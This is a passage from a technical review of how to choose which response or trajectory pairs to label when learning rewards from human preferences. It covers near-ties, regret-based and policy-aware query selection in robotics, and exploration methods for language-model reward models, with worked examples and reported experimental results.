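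Even if she wants every pair in the right order, she has no reason to label the near-duplicate, because its gap always has the same sign as the trade-off pair's. If the true weight of thoroughness were 1.01 instead of 1, establishing that sign with 95% confidence would take about 108,000 labels on the trade-off pair and about 43 million on the near-duplicate. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule would also choose the trade-off pair, because the confidence width and the estimated gap are both 20 times larger there.

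Near-duplicates matter little even for a policy that spreads its probability over several responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.2 in the gap of an evenly balanced tie lowered the regularized objective by 0.033. The same mistake about the weights produces an error of 0.01 in the near-duplicate's gap, which lowers the objective by about 0.0001. Group normalization could magnify that error, but labels on the trade-off pair would also correct it.

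These conclusions hold for pairs that are nearly identical in the features people care about. Two medical answers may be identical except that one recommends 10 milligrams of a drug and the other 100. A reward model whose features barely reflect the dose would predict a tie, even though one answer is far better. Nearly all annotators who noticed the dose would choose the same answer, so a few labels would reveal the error.

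*Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) proposes a rule that skips near-duplicates. The algorithm calculates how much two randomly drawn reward models that are still plausible disagree on average about a gap, and requests a label only if this disagreement exceeds a threshold. If the standard deviation of $\delta$ is 1, the average disagreement is 1.13 for the trade-off tie and 0.056 for the near-duplicate. With a threshold of 0.1, the rule would request about 500 labels on the trade-off tie and none on the near-duplicate.

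Wu and Sun also point out that two samples from the same policy become more alike as training makes the policy more predictable, so they compare a sample from the latest policy with one from an earlier policy. Their results are mainly theoretical. They prove that the method achieves a near-optimal tradeoff between regret and the number of questions.

The most informative responses may also be rare under the policy. Han and colleagues simulated a reward with shared linear weights and compared several ways of choosing pairs. Sampling responses from the starting policy gave poor results. Choosing pairs uniformly worked better, and choosing them for how informative they were about the final policy worked best.

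### Letting the designer define equivalent rewards

The value of knowing an exchange rate depends on where the developer will use it. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) gives her a way to specify this. An acquisition function is a formula that scores possible questions so that the learner can ask the best one. The paper's function includes an alignment metric $f(w,w')$, chosen by the developer, which measures how well two reward functions with parameters $w$ and $w'$ agree for her purpose. If two reward functions lead to the same behavior, she can count them as equivalent, and the learner then doesn't need to find out which one is true.

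Ideally, the learner would ask questions that bring its learned reward into agreement with the true one. It doesn't know the true reward, so Ellis and colleagues use a second random draw from the plausible reward functions in its place. The learner picks the question $Q$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_{q} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(q\mid Q,w)\,P(q\mid Q,w')\,f(w,w')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w''}\big[P(q\mid Q,w'')\big]}$$

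where $q$ runs over the possible answers and all the draws come from what the learner currently believes. The two probabilities in the numerator give more weight to reward functions that predicted the answer. The whole expression is the agreement that the learner expects between two plausible reward functions after hearing the answer. Computing it requires only one set of samples per question, which the learner can reuse for every candidate $Q$.

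Suppose four reward functions, A, B, C and D, are equally plausible. A and B lead to one behavior, C and D to another. Let $f$ be 0 if two reward functions lead to the same behavior and −1 otherwise. Two reward functions drawn independently at random lead to different behaviors half the time, so $f$ averages −0.5. One question would separate A and B from C and D, and another would separate A and C from B and D. If the answers are reliable, each question provides one bit of information. The first raises the expected average of $f$ to 0, because the remaining reward functions lead to the same behavior. The second leaves it at −0.5. A rule based on information gain scores the two questions equally, while the formula selects the first.

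Ellis and colleagues give three cases in which information gain goes wrong:

- If the goal is to find the best trajectory for a robot, many parameters may give the same one, and questions that separate them are wasted.
- If the goal is to compare any two trajectories, some parameters may affect only a few of them, but information gain treats all parameters as equally important.
- If people answer questions in one domain and the developer uses the reward in another, information gain takes no account of what the second domain contains.

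They also discuss the maximum-regret rule of Wilde and colleagues, which is better suited to finding the best trajectory. But the rule serves only that goal, and it requires the learner to compute the best trajectory for any reward function it considers, which may be impractical. Information gain is a special case of the new formula, with the log probability of the parameters as $f$.

The disagreement about near-ties can be expressed as a disagreement about which $f$ to use. A developer who wants every pair in the right order would set $f$ to the number of pairs on which two reward functions agree. A developer who wants low regret would set it to the negative of the reward lost by acting on one function when the other is true. If the policy is stochastic, she could use $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two resulting policies. Under all three choices, a label on a near-duplicate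 would barely raise the expected agreement, because the learner would gain so little information about the weights.

Ellis and colleagues tested three metrics. The first, based on log-likelihood, measures how probable each reward function makes the other's choices on a set of comparisons. If the two disagree about a pair, the penalty grows with the reward gap, so a reversed near-tie adds little to it. The second is EPIC distance, an existing measure designed to ignore changes in a reward function that don't affect the optimal policy. The third, called $\rho$-projection, turns the rewards of a set of trajectories into probabilities and compares those. These are the probabilities the KL-regularized policy would give the trajectories if $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy made them all equally likely.

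In the first of their experiments, the reward was a weighted sum of 15 features. The learner asked about trajectories whose features followed a normal distribution, but the metrics judged the reward on trajectories where ten of the features were always close to −1 or 1. Over 50 random sets of true weights, the log-likelihood and $\rho$-projection versions both clearly beat information gain, and each did best on its own metric. (EPIC needs step-by-step data that this experiment didn't have.)

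The second experiment simulated a robot arm feeding a patient. The learner had to find out where the patient wanted the spoon, and the reward fell with distance from that point. The learner asked about the movements of a Sawyer arm, but the reward it learned was meant to work for a different model, a Jaco. The experiment used 20 possible spoon positions and 100 runs. All three versions beat information gain on all three metrics.

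The third used comments from two Reddit forums, one for veterinary questions and one for philosophy questions. The learner asked about the quality of the veterinary comments and then judged the philosophical ones. The reward combined 11 features of each comment, including sentiment, readability and relevance to the original post, using 50 random sets of weights. The log-likelihood and $\rho$-projection versions again beat information gain. Surprisingly, the log-likelihood version eventually beat the $\rho$-projection version even on the $\rho$-projection metric, possibly because the method plans only one question ahead.

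Ellis and colleagues report an improvement of up to 85% over information gain in learning rewards for new domains. This is good evidence that a learner should consider the intended use when choosing questions. It is weaker evidence about how many labels a near-tie deserves. The annotators were simulated, and about 95% of their answers matched the true reward, whereas answers on near-ties are close to random. The experiments also measured agreement between reward functions, not the reward a trained policy earned. Finally, the designer had to know which trajectories the new domain contained, and a developer preparing for unknown future policies does not know this.

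### Using the reward model again

Reusing a near-tie label to train later policies doesn't make the order of the two responses more valuable in itself. If the responses differ by 0.01 in true reward, confusing them can't lower the next policy's true reward by more than 0.01 either, provided people's preferences stay the same.

A policy's responses can change, though. Suppose a policy nearly always gives one excellent answer, and the next two candidates differ by 2. The order of those two hardly matters until a new safety rule forbids the excellent answer. Then it determines what users read. The developer may have learned the weights that determine this gap from labels on a trade-off tie, which would be a reason to measure such ties. The gap's importance alone is not a reason to measure near-ties, because the gap was always large.

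Razin and colleagues provide some evidence on how to prepare for unfamiliar responses. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs, some written by the policy they were about to train and the rest from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset.

| Share of prompts with the policy's own pairs | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|
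| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

Using responses that didn't come from the policy for a quarter of the prompts reduced accuracy on the policy's own responses by only 0.4 percentage points and raised accuracy on other responses by more than 10. Labeling varied responses therefore seems to help protect accuracy if the policy changes. The experiment didn't separate near-ties from other pairs, so it only shows a benefit from variety in general.

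Two other papers from 2025 report partial success in transferring reward models to new policies. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, researchers updated a reward model alongside a Llama policy, then used it to train a Mistral policy. The Mistral policy scored up to 4.8 points higher on a standard chat benchmark than one trained with the original reward model. In *MASPRM*, researchers trained a reward model on the work of agents built on one small language model, then used it without retraining to guide agents built on another. It improved accuracy by 8.7 to 13.0 points over ranking answers by the policy's own probabilities.

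*MASPRM* also tests reward models on tasks they weren't trained on. On grade-school math problems, accuracy was 62.5% without a learned reward model, 73.6% with one trained on harder math and 82.9% with one trained on the same kind of problem. The model trained on harder math therefore provided 54% of the gain from the model trained on grade-school math. In the paper's other three transfers, the share was 58% or 59%. However, these tasks have checkable answers, and transfer may be harder when the reward depends on taste.

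A reward model that works well for one use can fail in another. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, tested 113 of them in best-of-N sampling and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and results. It also used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Those results dropped significantly if the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or if the reward model had learned from a different set of prompts. The paper advises developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model instead of reusing the model. The labels could therefore remain useful for training a new reward model when the old one no longer works well.

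Razin and colleagues explain one way that reusing a reward model can fail. The model may give clearly different scores to one policy's responses but almost the same score to everything another policy produces, so the second policy learns slowly. They prove that which of two reward models trains a policy better can depend on the starting policy. In tests with four public reward models, the best one varied between language models.

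*RewardBench 2* includes a test of how reward models handle true ties. One prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. This is a sensible standard for a reward model that other people will reuse, because it doesn't require a winner among the seven colors. Scores on this part of the benchmark correlated less with later results, but the researchers note that their other tests didn't directly measure this skill.

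*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) proposes a measure of an old reward model's quality that fits the same view. The measure is how much of the regularized objective would be lost by optimizing a policy for the old model instead of the true reward. An old model could misorder thousands of near-ties and still score well, as long as its errors in the reward gaps were small.

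### Collecting labels again

One reply to the argument from reuse is that the developer can wait until the policy changes and then collect labels on its new responses, instead of guessing now which exchange rates it will need. In the two-feature example, this would take 46 labels on the later pair instead of 133 on the trade-off tie, and she would avoid collecting information that no later policy uses.

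New labels also correct a problem that extra precision on old pairs cannot. The two-feature example assumes that the weights are the same everywhere, but people may value thoroughness in short answers and tire of it in long ones. An exchange rate learned from short answers would then be wrong once the policy writes longer ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the general point that if a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses give the best fit for those responses, but usually not for a later policy's.

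A fixed reward model can stop helping a policy as training continues. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), researchers trained a language model to judge responses and used its verdicts to train a policy. When the judge reasoned before answering, the policy's rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with the off-the-shelf version of the judge was rated 542 at that step. The first policy may have moved away from the responses its judge could assess reliably, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. When the judges answered without reasoning, the policy trained with the trained judge stayed ahead throughout.

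Ackermann and colleagues consider new labels costly and slow to collect, so their method reuses the old ones. It retrains the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. If both responses in a pair have become ten times as likely, the pair's weight rises by a factor of 100. On a summarization task with a small language model, the policy's win rate against reference summaries was 73.6%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO, as judged by a larger reward model.

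Old labels can thus help a later policy, but reweighting them explains only part of the gain. The method also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the previous policy instead of the original one. In a separate run, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The researchers also softened the weights by raising them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 100 into 1.005, though weights for long responses can be far more extreme than 100. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports that another approach, continually adapting the reward model to the latest policy's responses, made training faster.

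Repeated labeling is also limited because the reward model has to score responses before anyone has labeled them. Ackermann and colleagues trained on 100,000 samples between reward model updates. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model ranks new candidates for every user, who won't wait for annotators to compare them. Until the next round of labels, the developer has to rely on the exchange rates already learned, which is a good reason to include varied trade-off pairs in every round, even if some turn out to be ties, and to leave out near-duplicates.

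## Regret-based question selection in planning and robotics

A developer who includes varied trade-off pairs in every round will collect some labels that never affect the policy. She could avoid this by calculating the best policy for each plausible reward and asking only questions whose answers would change which policy she chooses. Language models have far too many possible responses for this calculation, but computers can do it exactly or approximately for small planning problems and some robot tasks. Researchers in those areas have therefore been able to compare questions that target the policy with questions that only reduce uncertainty about the reward.

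In planning and robotics tasks, a policy chooses a series of actions instead of one response. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each action in each state. A policy's return is its total reward, with rewards discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. If one policy earns 0.01 more than another at every step, its return is 0.2 higher with $\gamma = 0.95$ and 1 higher with $\gamma = 0.99$. Two actions can therefore be nearly tied even if the policies that repeat them are not. Regret here means a difference in return.

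### Asking about the worst case

Regan and Boutilier start with an upper and a lower bound on every unknown reward. They imagine an adversary who sees the chosen policy and then picks the rewards, within those bounds, that make it look worst next to some rival policy. The loss in that case is the policy's maximum regret, and the learner adopts the policy with the smallest one:

$$\min_{f}\ \max_{r}\ \max_{g}\ (r\cdot g - r\cdot f)$$

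Here $f$ and $g$ list how often the chosen policy and the rival take each action in each state, so $r\cdot f$ is the chosen policy's return. If the result is 0.5, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than 0.5, whatever the true rewards are.

Suppose a robot has time for one of three errands, and the developer knows only a range for the value of each.

| Errand | Possible value | Worst case if the robot chooses it | Maximum regret |
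|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 to 7 | A is worth 5 and B is worth 8 | 3 |
| B | 2 to 8 | B is worth 2 and A is worth 7 | 5 |
| C | −9 to 4 | C is worth −9 and B is worth 8 | 17 |

The robot should choose A for now. Errand C has the widest range, but it can't be better than A, so learning more about it wouldn't change the robot's choice. A question about B is more useful. If B is worth less than 5, A is certainly the best errand and the regret is zero. If B is worth at least 5, the robot switches to B and its maximum regret falls to 2.

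Regan and Boutilier ask questions of exactly this kind, "Is this reward at least $b$?", with $b$ at the middle of the range. (The developer can rephrase one as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, as the clinicians did in the prenatal testing study.) Their rule for choosing the question has four steps:

1. Find the policy with the smallest maximum regret, along with the adversary's rival policy.
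2. Multiply the width of each reward's range by how often the chosen policy or the rival collects that reward, whichever is more often.
3. Ask about the reward with the largest product, and halve its range according to the answer.
4. Repeat until the maximum regret is low enough.

A reward that neither policy collects scores zero, however uncertain it is. The baseline rule is to ask about the reward with the widest range, which in the example is errand C.

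Regan and Boutilier compared the two rules on 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards (10 states and 5 actions). Their rule found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions. Proving that the policy was optimal, which requires a maximum regret of zero, took longer but still fewer than 100 questions on average. Regret fell more slowly with the baseline.

The baseline did better on reward error. By the end, it had shrunk the total width of the ranges to 15.6% of the original, compared with 67.8% for the regret-based rule. The regret-based rule selected no questions about most of the rewards, but as many as eight about some of the important ones. It therefore produced better policies even though the rewards were estimated much less precisely overall.

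A second task, dividing computing resources between two servers as demand changed, had 900 combinations of state and action. Both the maximum regret and the true regret were almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations on average. Regan and Boutilier also tried a more cautious criterion, which selects the policy with the best worst-case return, with questions about the rewards that this policy collects. These questions covered 68% of the combinations and led to worse policies. In the errand example, the robot would also choose A under the cautious criterion, but the next question would be about A's value, because the criterion doesn't account for what the robot might be missing by not choosing B.

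These learners treat every answer as correct. If someone wrongly answered that B is worth less than 5, the learner would permanently rule out B's true value. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work.

### Comparing two plausible best paths

The maximum-regret rule of Wilde and colleagues allows for wrong answers and uses comparisons instead of bounds. A person looks at two paths a robot could take and picks the better one. The cost of a path is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from other cars, and the robot has to learn the weights. The rule works as follows:

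1. Draw a sample of possible weights and compute the best path for each.
2. For every two sets of weights, calculate how badly each one's best path does under the other.
3. Multiply the result by the current probabilities of both sets of weights.
4. Show the user the two paths with the highest score.
5. Raise the probability of weights that agree with the user's choice and lower the probability of the others.

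If $x_w$ is the best path for weights $w$, and $c(x,w)$ is the cost of path $x$ under those weights, the score is

$$P(w)\,P(w')\left[\frac{c(x_w,w')}{c(x_{w'},w')}+\frac{c(x_{w'},w)}{c(x_w,w)}\right]$$

Each ratio is 1 if the two sets of weights agree on the best path, and larger if acting on the wrong weights would be costly. (In the driving tasks below, where paths earn rewards, the fractional loss of reward replaces the ratio.)

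For example, a delivery robot can go straight through a crowd, which takes 10 minutes and includes 10 crowded meters, or take a 20-minute detour that avoids the crowd. Each minute costs 1, so the detour always costs 20. The weight is the cost of each crowded meter. The direct route costs 11 if the weight is 0.1, 40 if it is 3, and 100 if it is 9. The bracketed term is 3.8 for the weights 0.1 and 3, which favor different routes. It is only 2, its lowest possible value, for the weights 3 and 9, because the detour is better under both, even though these weights are about twice as far apart.

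Wilde and colleagues tested the rule in three simulated tasks, with 200 runs of ten questions. In Driver, a car shares a three-lane road with another vehicle. Extended Driver adds features such as acceleration and distance traveled. In Mobile, a robot crosses a building with 18 areas that the user may want it to use or avoid. The baseline method selected the questions that would provide the most information about the weights. The weight error measures how much the learned weights differ in direction from the true ones. The path error measures how much worse the learned path is than the best one, so 0.05 means 5% worse.

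| Task | Features | Weight error | Path error with entropy-based questions | Path error with maximum-regret questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 4 | Lower with entropy-based questions | Slightly lower for the last two questions | Lower between questions 2 and 8 |
| Extended Driver | More than 4 | Little progress with either | Median about 0.05 after 10 questions | Median and mean near 0 after 8 questions |
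| Mobile | 19 | Equally poor with both | Median 0 but mean about 0.15 after 8 questions | Near 0 in almost every run after 5 questions |

In Driver, entropy-based questions recovered the weights better than regret-based ones, but both led to about equally good behavior. In the tasks with more features, regret-based questions led to better behavior, even though they didn't recover the weights any better. This fits their purpose, since more features presumably let the weights vary in more ways without changing the path. Even in Driver, the path errors of 3,000 random sets of weights clustered at a few values, while the weight errors were evenly spread.

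In the driving tasks, maximum regret compared paths that were optimal for some weights, while the baseline compared random paths, and this difference might have favored one of the rules. But Wilde and colleagues report that the baseline's results didn't change when it used optimal paths too, and in Mobile both rules used the same paths.

### Learning which policy earns more

With the maximum-regret rule, the user can only compare complete paths, and each has to be optimal for some plausible reward. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, separate the policies they want to tell apart from the questions they use to do it. Their method, IDRL, can use comparisons or numerical ratings, and can ask about a single state or a short clip of behavior. It repeats these steps:

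1. Draw several reward functions from the current beliefs and find the best policy for each.
2. Pick the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer is expected to reveal the most about that difference.
4. Update the beliefs about the reward.

In an example used to illustrate IDRL, a robot collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. It has time for four moves, and only two routes could be the best. Both routes include the cherry and neither reaches the pear, but one passes the apple and the other the corn. IDRL therefore asks only about the apple and the corn, while a method that tries to learn every reward equally well would ask about all four foods.

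The rule is easy to calculate if beliefs about the rewards follow a normal distribution. Let $v$ be the difference between how often the two policies visit each state, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the rewards. The difference in return then has variance

$$v^\top \Sigma\, v$$

IDRL picks the two policies whose difference in return has the largest variance, then picks the question that would reduce that variance most. Suppose the four foods have independent rewards, each with a variance of 1. The difference in return is the apple's reward minus the corn's, so its variance is 2. An exact rating of the cherry leaves this variance at 2, while an exact rating of the apple reduces it to 1. The formula has the same form as the variance in G-optimal design, but $v$ now describes two policies that might be optimal rather than any two responses in the pool.

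Lindner and colleagues considered asking the question that reveals the most about which policy is best, but rejected this partly because the answer hardly matters if the best candidates have similar returns. The invented pairs P1 and P2 show how this criterion differs from IDRL's if each response stands for a policy. In both pairs, either response is equally likely to be better, so learning which one is would provide one bit of information. But the standard deviation of the gap is 0.05 for P1 and 1 for P2, so IDRL would select a question about P2. P4 would almost never become a candidate, because its second response has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being optimal in each draw.

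The experiments used simulated answers. In the Driver task, IDRL found better policies with fewer questions than the other methods, including maximum regret, but its lead over plain information gain was small. Maximum regret did worse than Wilde and colleagues had reported, and Lindner and colleagues couldn't find out why because the original code wasn't public. Their own version used a different model of the reward and of the user's answers. It also measured regret as a difference instead of a ratio, on the advice of the method's inventors, because ratios make no sense with negative rewards. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against maximum regret.

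IDRL had a much larger advantage in two tasks where a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. One robot was a swimmer and the other a four-legged "ant". The expert rated short clips instead of comparing them, and each method could ask 20 questions. The table gives the regret of the resulting policies and the approximate computing time.

| Method | Regret, swimmer | Regret, ant | Hours of computing |
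|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 | 2 to 3 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 | 2 to 3 |
| IDRL, candidate policies computed once | 7.6 | 12 | 20 for the swimmer, 10 for the ant |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 | 40 |

Both baselines spread their questions over the whole corridor, so some questions were about places that didn't matter for improving the policy. IDRL first asked about clips near the starting point, then about clips further along as the policy learned to move. It found significantly better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward overall.

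The results were less consistent when Lindner and colleagues used neural networks for both the reward and the policy. With 1,400 comparisons in each of eight standard movement tasks, IDRL learned faster on average than information gain and random selection. It was clearly better in some tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop, but worse than random selection in a few others. The researchers suspect much of the variation came from which clips were available to compare.

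Questions that target one policy may also teach the learner less about other situations. Lindner and colleagues warn that IDRL might not be the best way to learn a reward for use in several environments. Wilde and colleagues offer indirect evidence, since they compared measures of error rather than ways of choosing questions. They took 200 estimates for each of 40 simulated users and checked how well the path error and weight error in one driving scene predicted the path error in five others. The correlation was 0.92 for path error and 0.28 for weight error, or 0.80 and 0.27 with the additional features. In Mobile, neither error was predictive, since knowing which areas to avoid on one trip reveals little about the areas on another. So when scenes are similar, a good path is better evidence that a reward will transfer than roughly correct weights are.

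### The cost of solving for many policies

All three methods ask fewer questions but need more computation. Regan and Boutilier's method alternates between finding the best policy against the adversary's moves so far and finding a new move for the adversary. The second step needs a binary variable for every combination of state and action, so solving it exactly is practical only for small problems. An approximation that relaxes these variables took less than three seconds per calculation in the server task. On random problems, its average error in the minimax regret was well under 10%.

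Wilde and colleagues did most of the computing before asking the first question. In the driving tasks, they found the best paths for 200 sets of weights, which gave 40,000 possible pairs to score. This approach works if the sample includes a set of weights close to the user's true preferences, which is harder to ensure as the number of features grows.

IDRL updates its candidates as it learns, which is better but takes more computing time. In the corridor tasks, the full version took about 37 hours longer than the baselines to choose 20 questions, or nearly two extra hours per question. This could be worthwhile if each answer requires an expert's time, but not if a crowd worker can answer in a minute. With neural networks, IDRL trained three extra policies and took about 80 hours on a graphics processor instead of 20, which added less than three minutes for each of the 1,400 comparisons.

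More recent work has reduced the compute needed for part of this calculation. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) track the uncertainty of a neural reward model within a small subspace of its weights, so they can draw many plausible reward models without training each one separately. IDRL could presumably use such draws in its first step, but it would still have to find a good policy for each. Zhou and Biyik choose questions by information gain, which they describe as the state of the art for simpler reward models, although Ellis and colleagues had outperformed it in 2024 by accounting for how the reward would be used.

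### Asking about what the policy does now

Asking about the policy's recent behavior takes much less computation. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, investigated why elaborate rules for choosing questions often barely beat random choice when a robot learns from comparisons. These rules usually search a record of the robot's past behavior for clips on which several reward models disagree. Hu and colleagues found that these clips often showed behavior the current policy was unlikely to repeat, so the answers could improve the reward model as a whole while giving the policy little help with its next step. They call this query-policy misalignment.

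In one example, an agent has to cross a square from one corner to the other and receives only eight labels. Both random selection and selection by disagreement often picked clips from places the agent no longer visited. The agent learned considerably faster when the clips came from its latest attempts.

Hu and colleagues support the idea with an error bound. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's average error over the states and actions that the current policy visits. Training also estimates the policy's long-run return from the learned reward, with an average error of at most $\alpha$. The error in the estimated return is then at most

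$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 can add up to an error of 1 in the policy's estimated return. Errors in places the policy never visits don't affect the bound. However, the bound only covers evaluating the current policy, and improving it also requires some knowledge of actions it rarely takes. To test whether broader questions would help, Hu and colleagues took 20% or 50% of the questions from the full record. The robots learned less well, which suggests that with few labels the policy benefits more from local guidance.

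The QPA method picks pairs of clips at random, in most tasks from the latest 10 attempts, whereas the standard setting keeps 100. QPA doesn't calculate regret or any other measure of a question's value. The table compares it with PEBBLE and SURF, which choose questions by disagreement. The scores are averages over five runs, and the last column is for a policy trained directly on the true reward.

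| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Robot arm, opening a door (% success) | 3,000 | 80 | 50 | 84 | 100 |

In this comparison, QPA had the highest average of the three in every task and with every number of labels. The scores varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 300 for QPA on the four-legged walking task, so the size of any single gain is uncertain.

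QPA's gains also come partly from drawing half of its training experience from recent attempts and from cutting each labeled pair into 20 shorter ones to get more out of every label. Hu and colleagues therefore ran PEBBLE with only the choice of questions changed. In the three tasks they tried, the questions covered behavior that the current policy was much more likely to produce, and the policy did considerably better. This is good evidence that a question's relevance to the policy matters. It is weaker evidence about regret, since QPA doesn't distinguish recent pairs with large gaps from those with small ones.

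Questions can also draw on attempts that are too recent. Keeping only the latest five attempts didn't always give better results than keeping the latest 10, possibly because the clips became near-duplicates and comparing them revealed little. For one of the door tasks, Hu and colleagues used the latest 60.

### How near-ties entered the experiments

The regret-based rules tended to avoid near-ties, although they weren't designed to. Wilde and colleagues calculated the probability that their simulated users would pick the truly better path. The users' answers followed the Bradley–Terry model, so this probability is higher when the gap between the two paths is larger.

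| Task | Chance of a correct answer, entropy-based questions | Chance of a correct answer, maximum-regret questions |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 84% | 94% |
| Extended Driver | 92% | 96% |
| Mobile | 99% | 99% |

For a single pair, a chance of 94% corresponds to a gap of about 2.8, and 84% to a gap of about 1.7. Maximum regret selects two paths that would each be a bad choice if the user preferred the other. Such paths are usually easy to tell apart, but the rule doesn't exclude near-ties. In Driver, some of the later questions were much harder, probably because the robot had almost finished learning and only similar paths were left to compare. A developer could stop asking at that point, when the highest score falls below a chosen limit.

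The baseline's questions weren't mostly near-ties either, so these experiments compare two ways of choosing among fairly clear pairs. The advantage of regret-based questions came mainly from ignoring rewards and weights that don't affect the policy. None of the experiments varied the number of labels on near-ties while keeping the other questions the same, so none directly tested whether more precision on near-ties is worth the extra labels.

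Most of the simulations also left out annotator noise, the main reason near-ties take so many labels. Regan and Boutilier assumed correct answers, and Hu and colleagues' simulated judge compared the true rewards of the two clips. Such a judge can order two clips whose rewards differ by 0.1 with a single answer, whereas noisy annotators would need about 1,080 labels for 95% confidence. Rules that avoid near-ties might therefore save even more labels with real people. But most of the rewards were simple sums of known features or tables of separate values, and the saving could shrink if the learner's model of the reward is wrong.

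Hu and colleagues ran one small test with people, in which two annotators gave 100 labels on the running cheetah. QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. The human labels also led to a more natural gait than the simulated labels, which rewarded only forward speed and sometimes produced a cheetah that rolled over. The annotators could skip any pair they found too hard to judge, and skipped pairs didn't count toward the 100. The cheetah still learned to run, even though the test left out many of the pairs that would have taken the most effort to judge.

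Skipping a pair throws away the information that someone found it hard to judge. Regan and Boutilier suggest letting the learner assume, when a person answers "I'm not sure", that the reward lies within a small distance of the value in the question. In the errand example, a clear answer about whether B is worth at least 5 leaves a range of width 3 for B's value. With a distance of 0.25, "I'm not sure" narrows the range to between 4.75 and 5.25. Errand A is worth at least 5, so the robot can choose A and lose at most 0.25.

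The same approach could work for response pairs. Wilde and colleagues also propose letting users say two options are equally good. One such answer could replace hundreds of forced choices that split evenly. The developer would have to make sure the annotator had studied both responses, because a hurried annotator may also be unsure about a pair with a large gap.

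## Policy-aware question selection for language models

Developers of language models can't compute the best policy for each plausible reward, so they sample several responses from the model, and a selection rule picks two for an annotator to compare. Some rules depend only on how uncertain the rewards are, while policy-aware rules also depend on which responses the trained policy is likely to give.

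### Choosing two responses out of a hundred

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of rule in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. For each prompt, a small language model, Gemini Nano, wrote 100 candidate responses. In place of annotators, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro labeled one pair per prompt, with noise that followed the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers trained ten small reward networks on these labels and used disagreement among the networks to measure reward uncertainty.

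They compared four ways of choosing the pair:

- Passive exploration takes two responses straight from the language model.
- Boltzmann exploration favors responses with high scores from a single reward model and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair whose predicted preference probability varies most across the networks.
- Double Thompson sampling picks one network at random and takes its favorite response, then draws networks again until one has a different favorite. After 30 failed draws, it takes a random response as the second.

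They tested the reward model by using it for best-of-100 sampling on 2,048 new prompts. The score was the average probability that the simulated annotator would prefer the selected response to a single ordinary response from Gemini Nano.

Double Thompson sampling did best, needing only about a tenth of the 30,000 labels that passive exploration used to reach the same level. Infomax started very well but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax gathers information about rewards whether or not it helps to find good responses, and may keep refining its estimate of a response that earlier labels have already shown to be poor. Boltzmann exploration was the best method that used a single reward model, but it needed far more labels than double Thompson sampling, so comparing high-scoring responses without a measure of uncertainty wasn't enough to match the best method.

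A hypothetical prompt with five candidate responses shows how the two rules differ. The developer knows that A and B both have a reward of about 5, and her estimate of the gap between them has a standard deviation of only 0.05. She estimates the reward of C at 4.5 and those of D and E at 0, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Pair | Estimated gap and its standard deviation | Infomax score | How often double Thompson sampling picks it | Value of learning the gap |
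|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0, 0.05 | 0.0002 | 37% | 0.02 |
| C and either A or B | 0.5, 1 | 0.041 | 63% | 0.20 |
| D and E | 0, 1.4 | 0.068 | almost never | almost 0 |

Infomax would pick D and E, though neither has a realistic chance of being the best response. Double Thompson sampling usually picks the most valuable comparison, but over a third of its questions compare A and B, which are already known to be nearly tied. Each is the favorite in about 35% of draws, and the rule doesn't account for how little she would lose by confusing them. Lindner and colleagues rejected a similar criterion for robots partly for this reason.

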